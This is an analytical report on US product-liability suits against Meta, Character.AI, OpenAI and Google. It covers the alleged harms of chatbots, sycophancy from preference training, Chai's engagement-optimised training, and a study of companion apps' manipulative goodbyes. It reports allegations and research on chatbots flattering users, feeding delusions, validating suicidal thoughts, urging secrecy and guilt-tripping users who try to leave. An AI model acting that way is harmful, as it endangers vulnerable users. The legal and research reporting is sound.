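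K.G.M. is therefore still the only plaintiff in the Los Angeles proceeding whose case a jury has decided. Kuhl has planned another wave of trials for 2027. In May, Meta settled with the Breathitt County school district, whose case would have been the first to go to trial in the federal litigation. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' lawyers as saying that 1,200 other districts still had claims.

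The autumn settlements suggest that Meta and Snap judge each plaintiff separately. They don't prove that the verdict frightened the companies, since Snap had settled with K.G.M. before any verdict and Meta held out against R.K.C. after losing one. The settlements also leave later plaintiffs with very little information, which Goldman notes partly defeats the point of bellwether trials.

### Rulings in favor of the companies

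The four school districts appealed Kuhl's 2024 ruling, but in November 2026 a California appeals court agreed with her that they could not pursue negligence and nuisance claims, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. In *Court Dismisses School Districts’ Lawsuits Over Social Media “Addiction”*, Goldman (2024) had expected the appeal and thought the districts obviously had no basis to sue.

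This decision comes from an appellate court, so if the opinion is published, it has more legal force in California than the K.G.M. verdict. But it covers the districts' claims for what they had spent on students' problems, while K.G.M. sued over harm to herself. Kuhl rejected the districts' claims and upheld K.G.M.'s verdict without contradicting herself. The appellate ruling could therefore be a serious obstacle for a school that sues a chatbot maker over the cost of extra counselors, but it is much less help to the company against a user who was hurt or parents whose child died.

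*De Leon v. DraftKings* is closer to K.G.M.'s theory. The plaintiffs claimed that the design of an online gambling service had addicted them. A federal court in New York dismissed those claims on December 11, 2025, holding that New York law requires a physical injury to support a product liability theory, according to Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026). The law firm, which writes from the defense side, concludes that a plaintiff can overcome an immunity defense and still lose on an ordinary requirement such as injury.

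The decision has limited reach because it is a federal trial judge's interpretation of New York law. New York's own courts are free to disagree with it, and California judges can ignore it. If other courts adopted the same rule, families who allege that a chatbot contributed to a death or to self-harm could point to a bodily injury, but people who allege only emotional dependence, delusions or a ruined marriage might not be able to. K.G.M.'s injuries were mainly psychological, so a product liability claim like hers might well have failed in that New York court.

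### How a verdict moves other cases

A verdict does not bind judges in other cases, but it can change what those cases are worth. Most civil suits settle, and the parties base the settlement on what they expect a trial would bring.

Suppose, for example, that a woman sues a chatbot company, and that a jury would award her $4 million if she won. A trial and an appeal would cost her side $500,000 and the company $1 million. At first, both sides think she has a 20% chance of winning at trial and that any win would have a 50% chance of surviving an appeal. Her overall chance is 10%, which makes the claim worth $400,000 on average. That is less than her side's costs, so the company can offer nothing and expect her to give up.

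Then a jury elsewhere finds for another plaintiff with a similar claim, and both sides in her case raise their estimate of her chance with a jury to 60%. Her overall chance is now 30%, and the claim is worth $1.2 million. After costs, she expects $700,000 from a trial, so she should not settle for less. The company expects to lose $1.2 million and spend $1 million on the case, so it should be willing to pay up to $2.2 million to avoid a trial. A settlement halfway between the two would be $1.45 million.

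| Invented stage | Chance with a jury | Chance of surviving appeal | Overall chance | Settlement range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the other verdict | 20% | 50% | 10% | Little or nothing |
| After the other verdict | 60% | 50% | 30% | $0.7 million to $2.2 million |
| After an appeal court upholds it | 60% | 90% | 54% | $1.66 million to $3.16 million |
| After an appeal court rules out such claims | 60% | 0% | 0% | Nothing |

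The last row shows why Goldman is waiting for the appeals courts. Even a plaintiff who would probably persuade a jury will lose if the law bars the claim.

The K.G.M. verdict should also change the estimates less in chatbot suits than in suits over Instagram. The Los Angeles jurors saw evidence about scrolling, notifications and filters, and nobody knows whether transcripts of conversations with a chatbot would have made them more or less sympathetic to the plaintiff.

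The example leaves out the thousands of similar claims that a company like Meta faces. If paying one weak plaintiff $100,000 led 1,000 others to hold out for the same amount, the settlement would end up costing the company about $100 million, far more than a $1 million trial. That could explain why Meta refused to pay R.K.C. the small settlement that Goldman had expected. A chatbot maker facing only a few suits has less reason to refuse.

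Law firms make similar calculations. In most injury cases the plaintiff's firm pays the costs and takes a share of the money, often a third or more. In the invented example, a third of the $1.45 million settlement would bring the firm about $480,000, while the same case would have earned it nothing before the other verdict. Firms can also reuse their research and expert witnesses in later suits. Law firms were already bringing chatbot cases before the K.G.M. verdict. By December 2025, three months earlier, California's courts were considering whether to coordinate several suits against OpenAI. Arnold & Porter thought the plaintiffs were borrowing tactics from litigation over social media and pharmaceuticals.

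Insurers may also respond to a large verdict by charging more, limiting what they will pay, or excluding a type of harm from new policies. California does not let companies insure against punitive damages, so Meta and YouTube would have to pay the punitive half of K.G.M.'s award themselves. They can easily afford it, but a small companion chatbot company might not survive a similar award, and it might struggle to buy insurance even for ordinary damages.

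Later plaintiffs can also use the internal documents that K.G.M.'s lawyers showed jurors as evidence against Meta and YouTube. Those documents contain little about what OpenAI or Character.AI knew, so people who sue those companies need the companies' own internal documents. They usually get them through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant records. EPIC says that technology companies try hard to avoid discovery, and that an immediate appeal over Section 230 could have delayed it. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore probably does more than the verdict to help chatbot plaintiffs get evidence.

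Arnold & Porter advises AI companies to prepare for discovery by recording why they made each safety decision and how they weighed the risks. In the firm's experience with long-running product cases, internal documents that lack context often contribute more to punitive damages than the design itself.

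## What do the suits against chatbot makers claim?

Users and families have filed at least two dozen private suits in the United States over deaths, mental illnesses and other injuries that they blame on a chatbot. In some, the plaintiffs say that a user became attached to a chatbot and dependent on it, which is close to what K.G.M. said about Instagram. In others, they blame the chatbot for feeding a delusion, helping a violent person or giving bad medical advice. A verdict about addictive design is less useful in those suits.

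The main suits are below. The harms listed are allegations.

| Case | Product | User's age | Harm alleged | Claims pleaded | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Character.AI | 14 | Emotional dependence; death | Strict liability, negligence, emotional distress, unjust enrichment, Florida consumer law | Settled in principle and dismissed, January 2026 |
| Peralta family | Character.AI | 13 | Death | Consumer protection, among others | Apparently settled in principle, January 2026 |
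| *Raine* | ChatGPT | 16 | Dependence; death | Strict liability, negligence, unfair competition, wrongful death, survival | In the coordinated proceeding |
| *Lacey*, *Shamblin*, *Enneking*, *Fox* | ChatGPT | 17; 23; 26 or 32; 48 | Dependence and delusions; death | Strict liability, negligence, breach of criminal statutes, unfair business practices, wrongful death | In the coordinated proceeding |
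| *Irwin*, *Madden*, *Brooks* | ChatGPT | 30; 32; 48 | Dependence and delusions | Strict liability, negligence, unfair business practices | In the coordinated proceeding |
| *First County Bank* (Suzanne Adams's estate) | ChatGPT | Adult | Delusions; the killing of the user's mother | Product liability, consumer law | In the coordinated proceeding |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate | ChatGPT | Adult | Delusions; the same killing and his own death | Wrongful death, among others | In federal court, after a judge refused a pause |
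| *Doe* | ChatGPT | Adult | Stalking of a former girlfriend | Negligent entrustment, negligence, strict liability | Temporary order, April 2026 |
| *Habib* | ChatGPT | 15 | Despair after philosophical conversations; death | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death, aiding suicide | Lawyers expect it to join the coordinated proceeding |
| Death of an adult user | Gemini | Adult | Death | Wrongful death | Open when last reported, March 2026 |
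| North Carolina couple | Gemini | 13 | Obsession; a suicide plan | Product liability, negligence | Moved to a California federal court, November 2026 |

A wrongful death claim compensates a family for its own loss, while a survival claim covers the damages the person who died could have recovered if they had lived.

### The Character.AI settlements

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which now employs both men. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had downloaded the Character.AI app in April 2023, according to Legal Newsline, and he died by suicide the following year, aged 14. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, Garcia alleged that his conversations on the app were sexually explicit and mentally harmful. She also alleged that his relationship with a chatbot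 drew him away from his family, and that the platform failed to respond properly when he wrote about harming himself. According to court documents cited in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, the chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it in the moments before his death. Judge Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead in May 2025, treating the app as a product for that purpose and leaving the question of speech open.

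The case never reached a jury. On January 6, 2026, the parties to a similar suit in Texas asked the court to pause it, announcing a settlement they thought would probably resolve the other cases too, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026). A filing in Garcia's case the next day announced "a mediated settlement in principle," according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that Conway dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or show good cause to reopen it.

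Court records show that Character.AI had agreed in principle to settle five lawsuits by early January, though Dupré wrote in March that it had settled one. Duffy found settlements in Garcia's case in Florida and in four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026) refers to motions in the courts of all four states.

One of the five was apparently the suit over Juliana Peralta, who was 13. Her family sued in September 2025, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026). It seems to be the case Law360 lists as *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, alongside a report that the companies had agreed to settle suits involving two teenagers' suicides. Garcia's lawyers had six suits against Character.AI pending in November 2025, and OpenClassActions still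 described some cases as open in June 2026, after the settlements.

The terms are confidential, and nobody admitted wrongdoing. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* still listed the settlement as pending in late February, when an Orlando law firm was claiming a share of the fees in Garcia's case.

The K.G.M. verdict could not have caused these settlements, because it came eleven weeks later. When Character.AI and Google announced them, the social media companies were still weeks away from trial, as Miller (2026) noted in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*. Character.AI and Google may have settled partly because they feared a bad result in Los Angeles. But they had a more direct reason, because Conway had refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims and they might have had to defend against those claims before a jury.

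### *Raine v. OpenAI*

On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died on April 11. According to their complaint, Edelson PC's *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Adam used ChatGPT for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar in September 2024, and within months it had become his closest confidant. After he wrote that he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show, and described itself as "Still your friend." The Raines also allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discussed methods with him and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. They seek damages and a court order requiring stronger safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

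The Raines allege that OpenAI's management shortened safety testing to rush out GPT-4o, the model Adam used, in May 2024 because it feared Google and other competitors. Unusually, they also sued unnamed investors for allegedly pushing for the early release.

OpenAI answered in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also argues that he misused the product.

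Either side can use the figure of 100 referrals. It suggests that a safeguard worked repeatedly, but also that OpenAI's system repeatedly recognized the danger. The Raines allege that the company tracked their son's decline without ever stopping the conversations.

### The seven suits of November 2025

On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed the seven suits against OpenAI mentioned earlier. Their petition to have the cases heard together, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), summarizes each one. Four suits are over the deaths of Amaurie Lacey, 17; Zane Shamblin, 23; Joshua Enneking, whose age the petition gives as 32 in one place and 26 in another; and Joe Ceccanti, 48, whose wife, Kate Fox, is the plaintiff. In the other three, Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks sued over their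 own injuries.

The plaintiffs in all seven suits claim strict product liability and negligence, both for the design and for the failure to warn. The K.G.M. jury considered only the negligence claims. In the four death cases, the plaintiffs also claim negligence per se, which lets them establish negligence by showing that the defendant broke a safety statute. They cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblins also cite the manslaughter law. K.G.M. made no such claim, and her verdict doesn't help with this one, because a claim that a chatbot encouraged a suicide depends on what it wrote, and the Los Angeles jury was instructed to set content aside.

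The petition describes each of the seven plaintiffs or their relatives, along with Adam Raine, as having suffered "AI-related delusional disorder" or similar harms. That is an odd description of Adam, whose parents' complaint focuses on dependence and suicidal thoughts. The lawyers had a reason to describe all the cases in the same words, because they were trying to show that the cases raised common questions. A judge deciding one plaintiff's case will need more detail. The petition also lists wrongful death, presumably by mistake, among the claims of Madden and Irwin, who are alive.

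### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

The seven plaintiffs wanted one judge to handle their cases and the Raines' case, under the same procedure that put K.G.M.'s case before Kuhl. This procedure, called coordination, lets one judge manage the evidence and decide the legal questions the suits share. The suits remain separate, so each plaintiff still has to prove his or her own injury.

OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams. The Raines had the most to lose from a delay because their case was the oldest and OpenAI had already answered their complaint.

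Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on February 3, 2026. His order covers twelve cases: the original eight, the bank's suit, and three newer ones (*DeCruise*, *Jacquez* and *Gray*). He left out a thirteenth, *Knowlton*, because he had no information that the parties had received proper notice. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) counted only ten in the first batch that California's Judicial Council agreed to coordinate in March. The proceeding's official name is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431.

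Murphy also stayed, or paused, all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over. During the stay, nobody could file a motion about discovery or challenge the legal basis of a complaint. The parties still had to negotiate in good faith over any discovery already under way.

By August the proceeding had a permanent judge, Ethan Schulman. He approved four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. Schulman warned that he would restructure the team if the lawyers did not cooperate "without undue disagreement or delay." That is the latest reported step, and no ruling on whether the complaints state valid claims or trial date has been reported.

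The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that preparing the original eight cases would require testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. They also told the court that settlements in large groups of injury cases almost always follow some form of coordination. The Character.AI deals are a partial exception, because those suits were in federal courts in four states.

Murphy designated the First Appellate District, based in San Francisco, to hear appeals. K.G.M.'s appeal will go to the Second Appellate District, in Los Angeles. A published opinion from the Second District would normally bind Schulman, but the First District justices could disagree with it.

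New suits keep arriving. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count four that Tech Justice Law and other firms filed in San Francisco on October 14, on top of a dozen earlier complaints by the same group. Its lawyers expect the new ones to join the coordinated proceeding. (Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day.)

### The Soelberg and Adams cases

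Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both of their estates have sued OpenAI over the deaths. Adams's estate alleges in state court that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose." Soelberg's estate sued in federal court about three weeks later, alleging that the chatbot validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes both suits.

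OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to pause his case while the state courts dealt with theirs. He declined in April 2026 because the state proceedings would not resolve every claim before him, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable or whether the estate had a good legal claim. Seeborg may therefore reach some of the shared legal questions before Schulman does.

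### The features in dispute

The petition alleges that five features of ChatGPT fostered psychological dependency: a persistent memory that stored intimate details, a human-like manner that suggested empathy, a tendency to mirror and affirm the user's emotions, pressure to continue the conversation, and availability at any hour. Some of these are closer than others to what K.G.M. complained about.

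| Feature blamed in the ChatGPT suits | Nearest feature in K.G.M. |
|---|---|
| Persistent memory | Algorithmic recommendations, which also adapt the service to the user |
| Human-like manner | None |
| Sycophancy | None, though beauty filters can also flatter |
| Prompting of further turns | Autoplay and infinite scroll |
| Constant availability | Infinite scroll, in that neither gives the user a natural stopping point |

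Prompting is the best match, because a chatbot that ends each answer with an offer to continue uses words to do roughly what autoplay does. Constant availability is the weakest item on the list, because nearly every app and website is available all night. A plaintiff would probably have to argue that a careful company would have added breaks or limits on use.

The human-like manner and the sycophancy, the two features with no real counterpart, matter most in the stories of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. The K.G.M. verdict is therefore least informative about the features central to these plaintiffs' claims. The Los Angeles jury never had to consider simulated affection, which another jury could find more troubling than an endless feed.

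The list appears almost word for word in the Raines' complaint, which the petitioners' lawyers at Tech Justice Law helped prepare before leaving that case. So its repetition across eight suits shows that lawyers settled on one theory, not that eight sets of plaintiffs independently noticed the same five features.

### The same lawyers

K.G.M.'s legal team overlaps considerably with the lawyers in the chatbot suits. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents her, also represented Garcia and the other families who settled with Character.AI. Mark Lanier's firm joined the center in the Shamblin family's suit more than four months before Lanier won K.G.M.'s case. Edelson PC, a separate firm, now represents the Raines and Adams's estate.

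This explains much of the resemblance between the two sets of lawsuits. The petitioners' lawyers say they want to apply traditional product liability to technology companies, and they were already doing so with chatbots in 2024. In K.G.M.'s trial, they gained experience persuading jurors that a company's design choices had hurt someone, which should be useful if one of the ChatGPT cases goes to trial.

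### Which suits fit the addictive design theory?

A rough test is whether the claim would still make sense if the person had used the product only once. K.G.M.'s claim would not, since she blamed years of compulsive use. Garcia's claim would not either, nor would most of what the Raines allege about attachment. But the Raines also say that ChatGPT gave their son dangerous information, which could happen in a single answer.

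The school suit over Gemini, Google's chatbot, closely resembles the K.G.M. case. A North Carolina couple allege that a version of Gemini on their 13-year-old daughter's school-issued laptop drew her into a "life-threatening obsession," according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Google also faces a suit over the death of an adult Gemini user. Dupré mentions that suit among the cases about people's relationships with chatbots.

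Mathias Habib's case is harder to classify. His family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT led a healthy 15-year-old, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Tech Justice Law (2026) says the complaint blames a product designed to maximize engagement. But his father describes "a few conversations" over three months. If the records show light use, OpenAI can argue that engagement features had little chance to affect him, much as Meta argued about R.K.C. The family would then have to rely more on what ChatGPT wrote.

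Suits about delusions only partly fit the addictive design argument. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, two of the October plaintiffs, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a related suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who says that he shared intense delusions with the chatbot and that it drove him deeper into them because it lacked safeguards. Sycophancy connects these cases to addictive design, because a chatbot that agrees with everything may both keep a person talking and strengthen a false belief. But the injury comes from the belief, so a user could be harmed this way without being addicted to the product.

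Suits over violence raise a further problem because the person hurt may never have used the chatbot. The K.G.M. jury decided whether the companies had failed to warn users, but Suzanne Adams was not a user. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

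The woman in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) pleads negligent entrustment, a better-fitting claim that doesn't require proof that anyone was addicted. It applies when someone supplies a dangerous thing to a person they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The classic example is lending a car to a drunk driver. She alleges that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her. OpenAI said it suspended his account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. She sued the next day, and her lawyer accused the company of refusing to act for months. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that a San Francisco judge quickly ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the man's chat logs.

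The medical cases have the least to do with K.G.M. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that kept her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's claim that the chatbot's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in the lung. One wrong answer could be enough for either claim. The plaintiffs can use ordinary arguments about negligence and warnings, but evidence that OpenAI wanted users to stay longer would add little.

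### How the companies have responded

The companies have generally offered condolences, defended their products and pointed to their work on safety, but they have also changed the products. Character.AI made the largest change in the fall of 2025. It promised that by November 25 it would identify users under 18 and stop them from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It also promised other restrictions until then and a separate service for minors afterwards. Matthew Bergman, who represented families suing the company, said he had not seen a defendant take responsibility like this in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

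That praise came from an opponent, which makes it better evidence than the joint statement Bergman's firm and Character.AI issued a week after the settlements. The statement praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps," but the two sides had just made a deal and had reason to be polite. How much the ban protects children depends on whether the company can tell who is under 18, and it does nothing for adults, who bring many of the suits against OpenAI.

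Both Character.AI and OpenAI have introduced parental controls, and OpenAI has set up a panel of health experts. Character.AI announced its ban almost five months before the K.G.M. verdict, so lawsuits were already pressuring chatbot companies.

A plaintiff might want to tell jurors that the company could have made these changes sooner. California generally does not let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. The state's Supreme Court has held that this rule does not apply to strict liability claims. This gives the people suing OpenAI in San Francisco a reason to keep their strict liability claims, a type of claim that K.G.M.'s jury never considered.

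## Is engineered attachment the business model?

The subheadline of Futrelle's article calls addictive features "basically the business model for companion bots." The evidence supports this for some companion apps but is weaker for ChatGPT, the product in most of the pending suits. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to give answers people like, and users' attachment to it looks more like a side effect than something OpenAI planned.

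A plaintiff can win without proving that engineered attachment is the company's business model, because a company can be negligent if it never wanted users to become attached but should have noticed that they had. Motive matters more for punitive damages.

### How the companies earn money

Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Every extra minute people spend on Instagram lets Meta show more ads, and it costs Meta little because users supply the posts.

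A chatbot company pays for the computing power used to generate each reply. If a hypothetical subscriber pays $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent, the company keeps $17 in a month with 300 replies but loses $10 in a month with 3,000. Heavy use therefore reduces the company's profit within the month, though it may also make the subscriber more likely to renew.

A chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee wants subscribers to renew, but like a gym, it earns most from those who seldom use the service. It therefore gains more from loyalty than from time spent chatting, and affection for a chatbot can produce loyalty. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) quotes a member of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners who had applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access to GPT-4o. The user called the companion on that model "my baby."

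Companion apps often combine several sources of income. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) lists subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and argues that all three reward longer engagement. That is clearly true of advertising and usually true of purchases, since a longer conversation gives the app more chances to sell something. It is only partly true of flat subscriptions, because the company earns more if a user stays subscribed for another month, but not if they chat for another hour.

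### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has carried ads since February 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) described the first test, with ads at the bottom of answers for American adults on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go plan. The more expensive plans have none. By late October, over 100,000 advertisers had used the system and OpenAI was offering it in 89 countries, according to the company's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

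Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said that ad sales were running at $2 billion a year before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The lower figure is $500 million a quarter, or roughly 5% of the $10 billion in third-quarter revenue reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That share could grow quickly, because ad sales were running at only $1 billion a year at the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

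The ads also give OpenAI a different incentive from Instagram's. OpenAI chooses ads partly by the subject of the conversation, and lets advertisers pay per view or per click. Payment per view rewards longer use. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* says that payment per click ties revenue to "user engagement," but this means engagement with the ad, so a short conversation about hotels in Santa Fe may earn OpenAI more than a long one about loneliness.

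OpenAI said that during the test it would show no ads to users it believed were under 18, and none near topics such as mental health. If it follows those rules, conversations like Adam Raine's would earn it no advertising money. Its examples of excluded topics do not include romance, so an adult's conversation with a simulated partner might still carry ads.

OpenAI says free users can turn off the ads if they accept fewer free messages a day. That trade makes sense only because each reply costs OpenAI money, which the ads help recover. As advertising grows, OpenAI will have less reason to want its heaviest free users to stop talking.

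This change came too late to explain most of the suits. Adam Raine died ten months before the ads began, and the seven plaintiffs of November 2025 had already sued. Someone who alleges harm from ChatGPT in 2027 will have a better argument about advertising than these earlier plaintiffs do.

### How training can produce flattery

A language model starts by learning to predict text. Companies then usually train it on human judgments, in roughly three steps:

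1. People compare several answers to the same question and say which they prefer.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those preferences.
3. The company adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree, even if nobody at the company decided that it should flatter users. De Freitas and his coauthors attribute sycophancy to this kind of training. The people rating answers may also see only one exchange at a time, so their ratings can't measure how six months of agreeable answers would affect a lonely person.

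Futrelle's phrase "sycophantic by design" goes a little too far, because it suggests that companies wanted the flattery. A developer may want useful answers and get flattery along with them. The important question for a negligence claim is whether a careful developer would have tested for flattery and corrected it.

### Chai trained for engagement directly

At least one companion company deliberately trained its chatbots for engagement. Researchers at Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, described how they did it in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The paper calls engagement and entertainment "the critical property to optimise" in a social chatbot.

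The training data consisted of 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot's reply. The replies were labeled automatically by what the user did next. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back, and in another, if the user did not press the button for a different reply. A reward model learned to predict these labels. When a new user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score.

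The researchers then compared users who had this system with users who had the same chatbot without it. As their main finding, they reported that the system increased average conversation length by up to 70%. In one large test, the increase was about 51%. In a month-long test, the best version raised the share of users still active on day 30 by 30.3%. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 users would have stayed active without the system, about 13 would with it.

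Retention did not rise in proportion to conversation length. When the researchers rewarded replies that kept a conversation going, conversations grew by 23.6% and day-30 retention by 12.1%. Rewarding replies that users did not ask to replace lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. A promise about time spent is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a company that wants subscribers to renew could train for retention without much increasing that time.

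Cost also limited what Chai did. Drafting eight replies instead of four made conversations about 7% longer but doubled the computing cost. Adding a one-second delay to each reply shortened conversations by 3%. The researchers stayed with four drafts as a compromise.

The paper is an unfinished draft, with "X%" in place of some results, and it concerns a small model from 2021. It is still unusually direct evidence, because the company described its aim and published the numbers. It could be very useful to a plaintiff suing Chai, but someone suing Character.AI or OpenAI would need evidence of how that company trained its own models.

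### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

De Freitas and his coauthors tested how six companion apps responded when a user tried to leave. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion, and then said goodbye with a line such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people then judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something.

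| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried ads in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for five apps. It excludes the sixth, Flourish, a public benefit corporation's wellness app, which the researchers studied as a contrast. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%. The abstract refers to "real farewells," but no human users took part.

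About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which many people would find harmless. Roughly 13% described physically restraining the user or implied that the user needed permission to leave.

The two apps with the highest rates of clingy goodbyes both carried ads, which fits Futrelle's argument. But Chai also carried ads and openly trained its models for engagement, and it had the lowest rate of the five. Six apps are too few to show that a particular business model causes clingy goodbyes.

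The test also doesn't show why the apps behaved this way. The researchers chose popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a character written as a jealous lover may object to a goodbye because that fits the role. A plaintiff would want internal records showing whether anyone at the company had asked for such replies or measured their effects.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether the tactics worked. They paid 1,161 adults to chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative messages. After the ordinary farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. The most effective manipulative reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who saw it sent an average of 3.6 further messages and stayed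 for 98 seconds.

The abstract describes this as an increase of up to 14 times. The absolute increase is less dramatic, since the best tactic added fewer than four messages and less than a minute and a half. But these people had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and the effect could be larger or smaller on someone who had been attached for months.

Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra activity, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of people who wrote again after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. That helps a plaintiff answer the argument that users stay because they like the product. The tactics could also lose money for a company that depends on renewals, because in another experiment they made people more likely to say they would stop using the app.

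ChatGPT was not one of the six apps. Anyone suing OpenAI can cite the results to show that such tactics are possible, but not that ChatGPT used them.

### Did love double engagement?

Futrelle writes that a study of nearly 400,000 messages, led by a Stanford researcher, found that "chatbot expressions of love doubled user engagement." The number of messages is right, but they came from only 19 people. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) recruited people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, many of them through a support group, and kept only conversations that showed signs of delusion. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

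An AI model labeled each message, for example as romantic or as a claim by the chatbot to be sentient. The researchers then measured how many more messages followed in the same conversation, adjusting for how far along it was. On average, more than twice as many messages followed a romantic message as followed other messages.

The researchers note that this is a correlation. Someone already absorbed in a conversation is more likely to write "I love you" and also more likely to keep typing, so the declaration may not have caused the extra messages. The result also covers romantic messages from both the user and the chatbot, whereas Futrelle mentions only the chatbot's. Moore and colleagues write in the abstract that such topics "could promote or result from" heavy use. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they write that relational themes "promoted" very long conversations.

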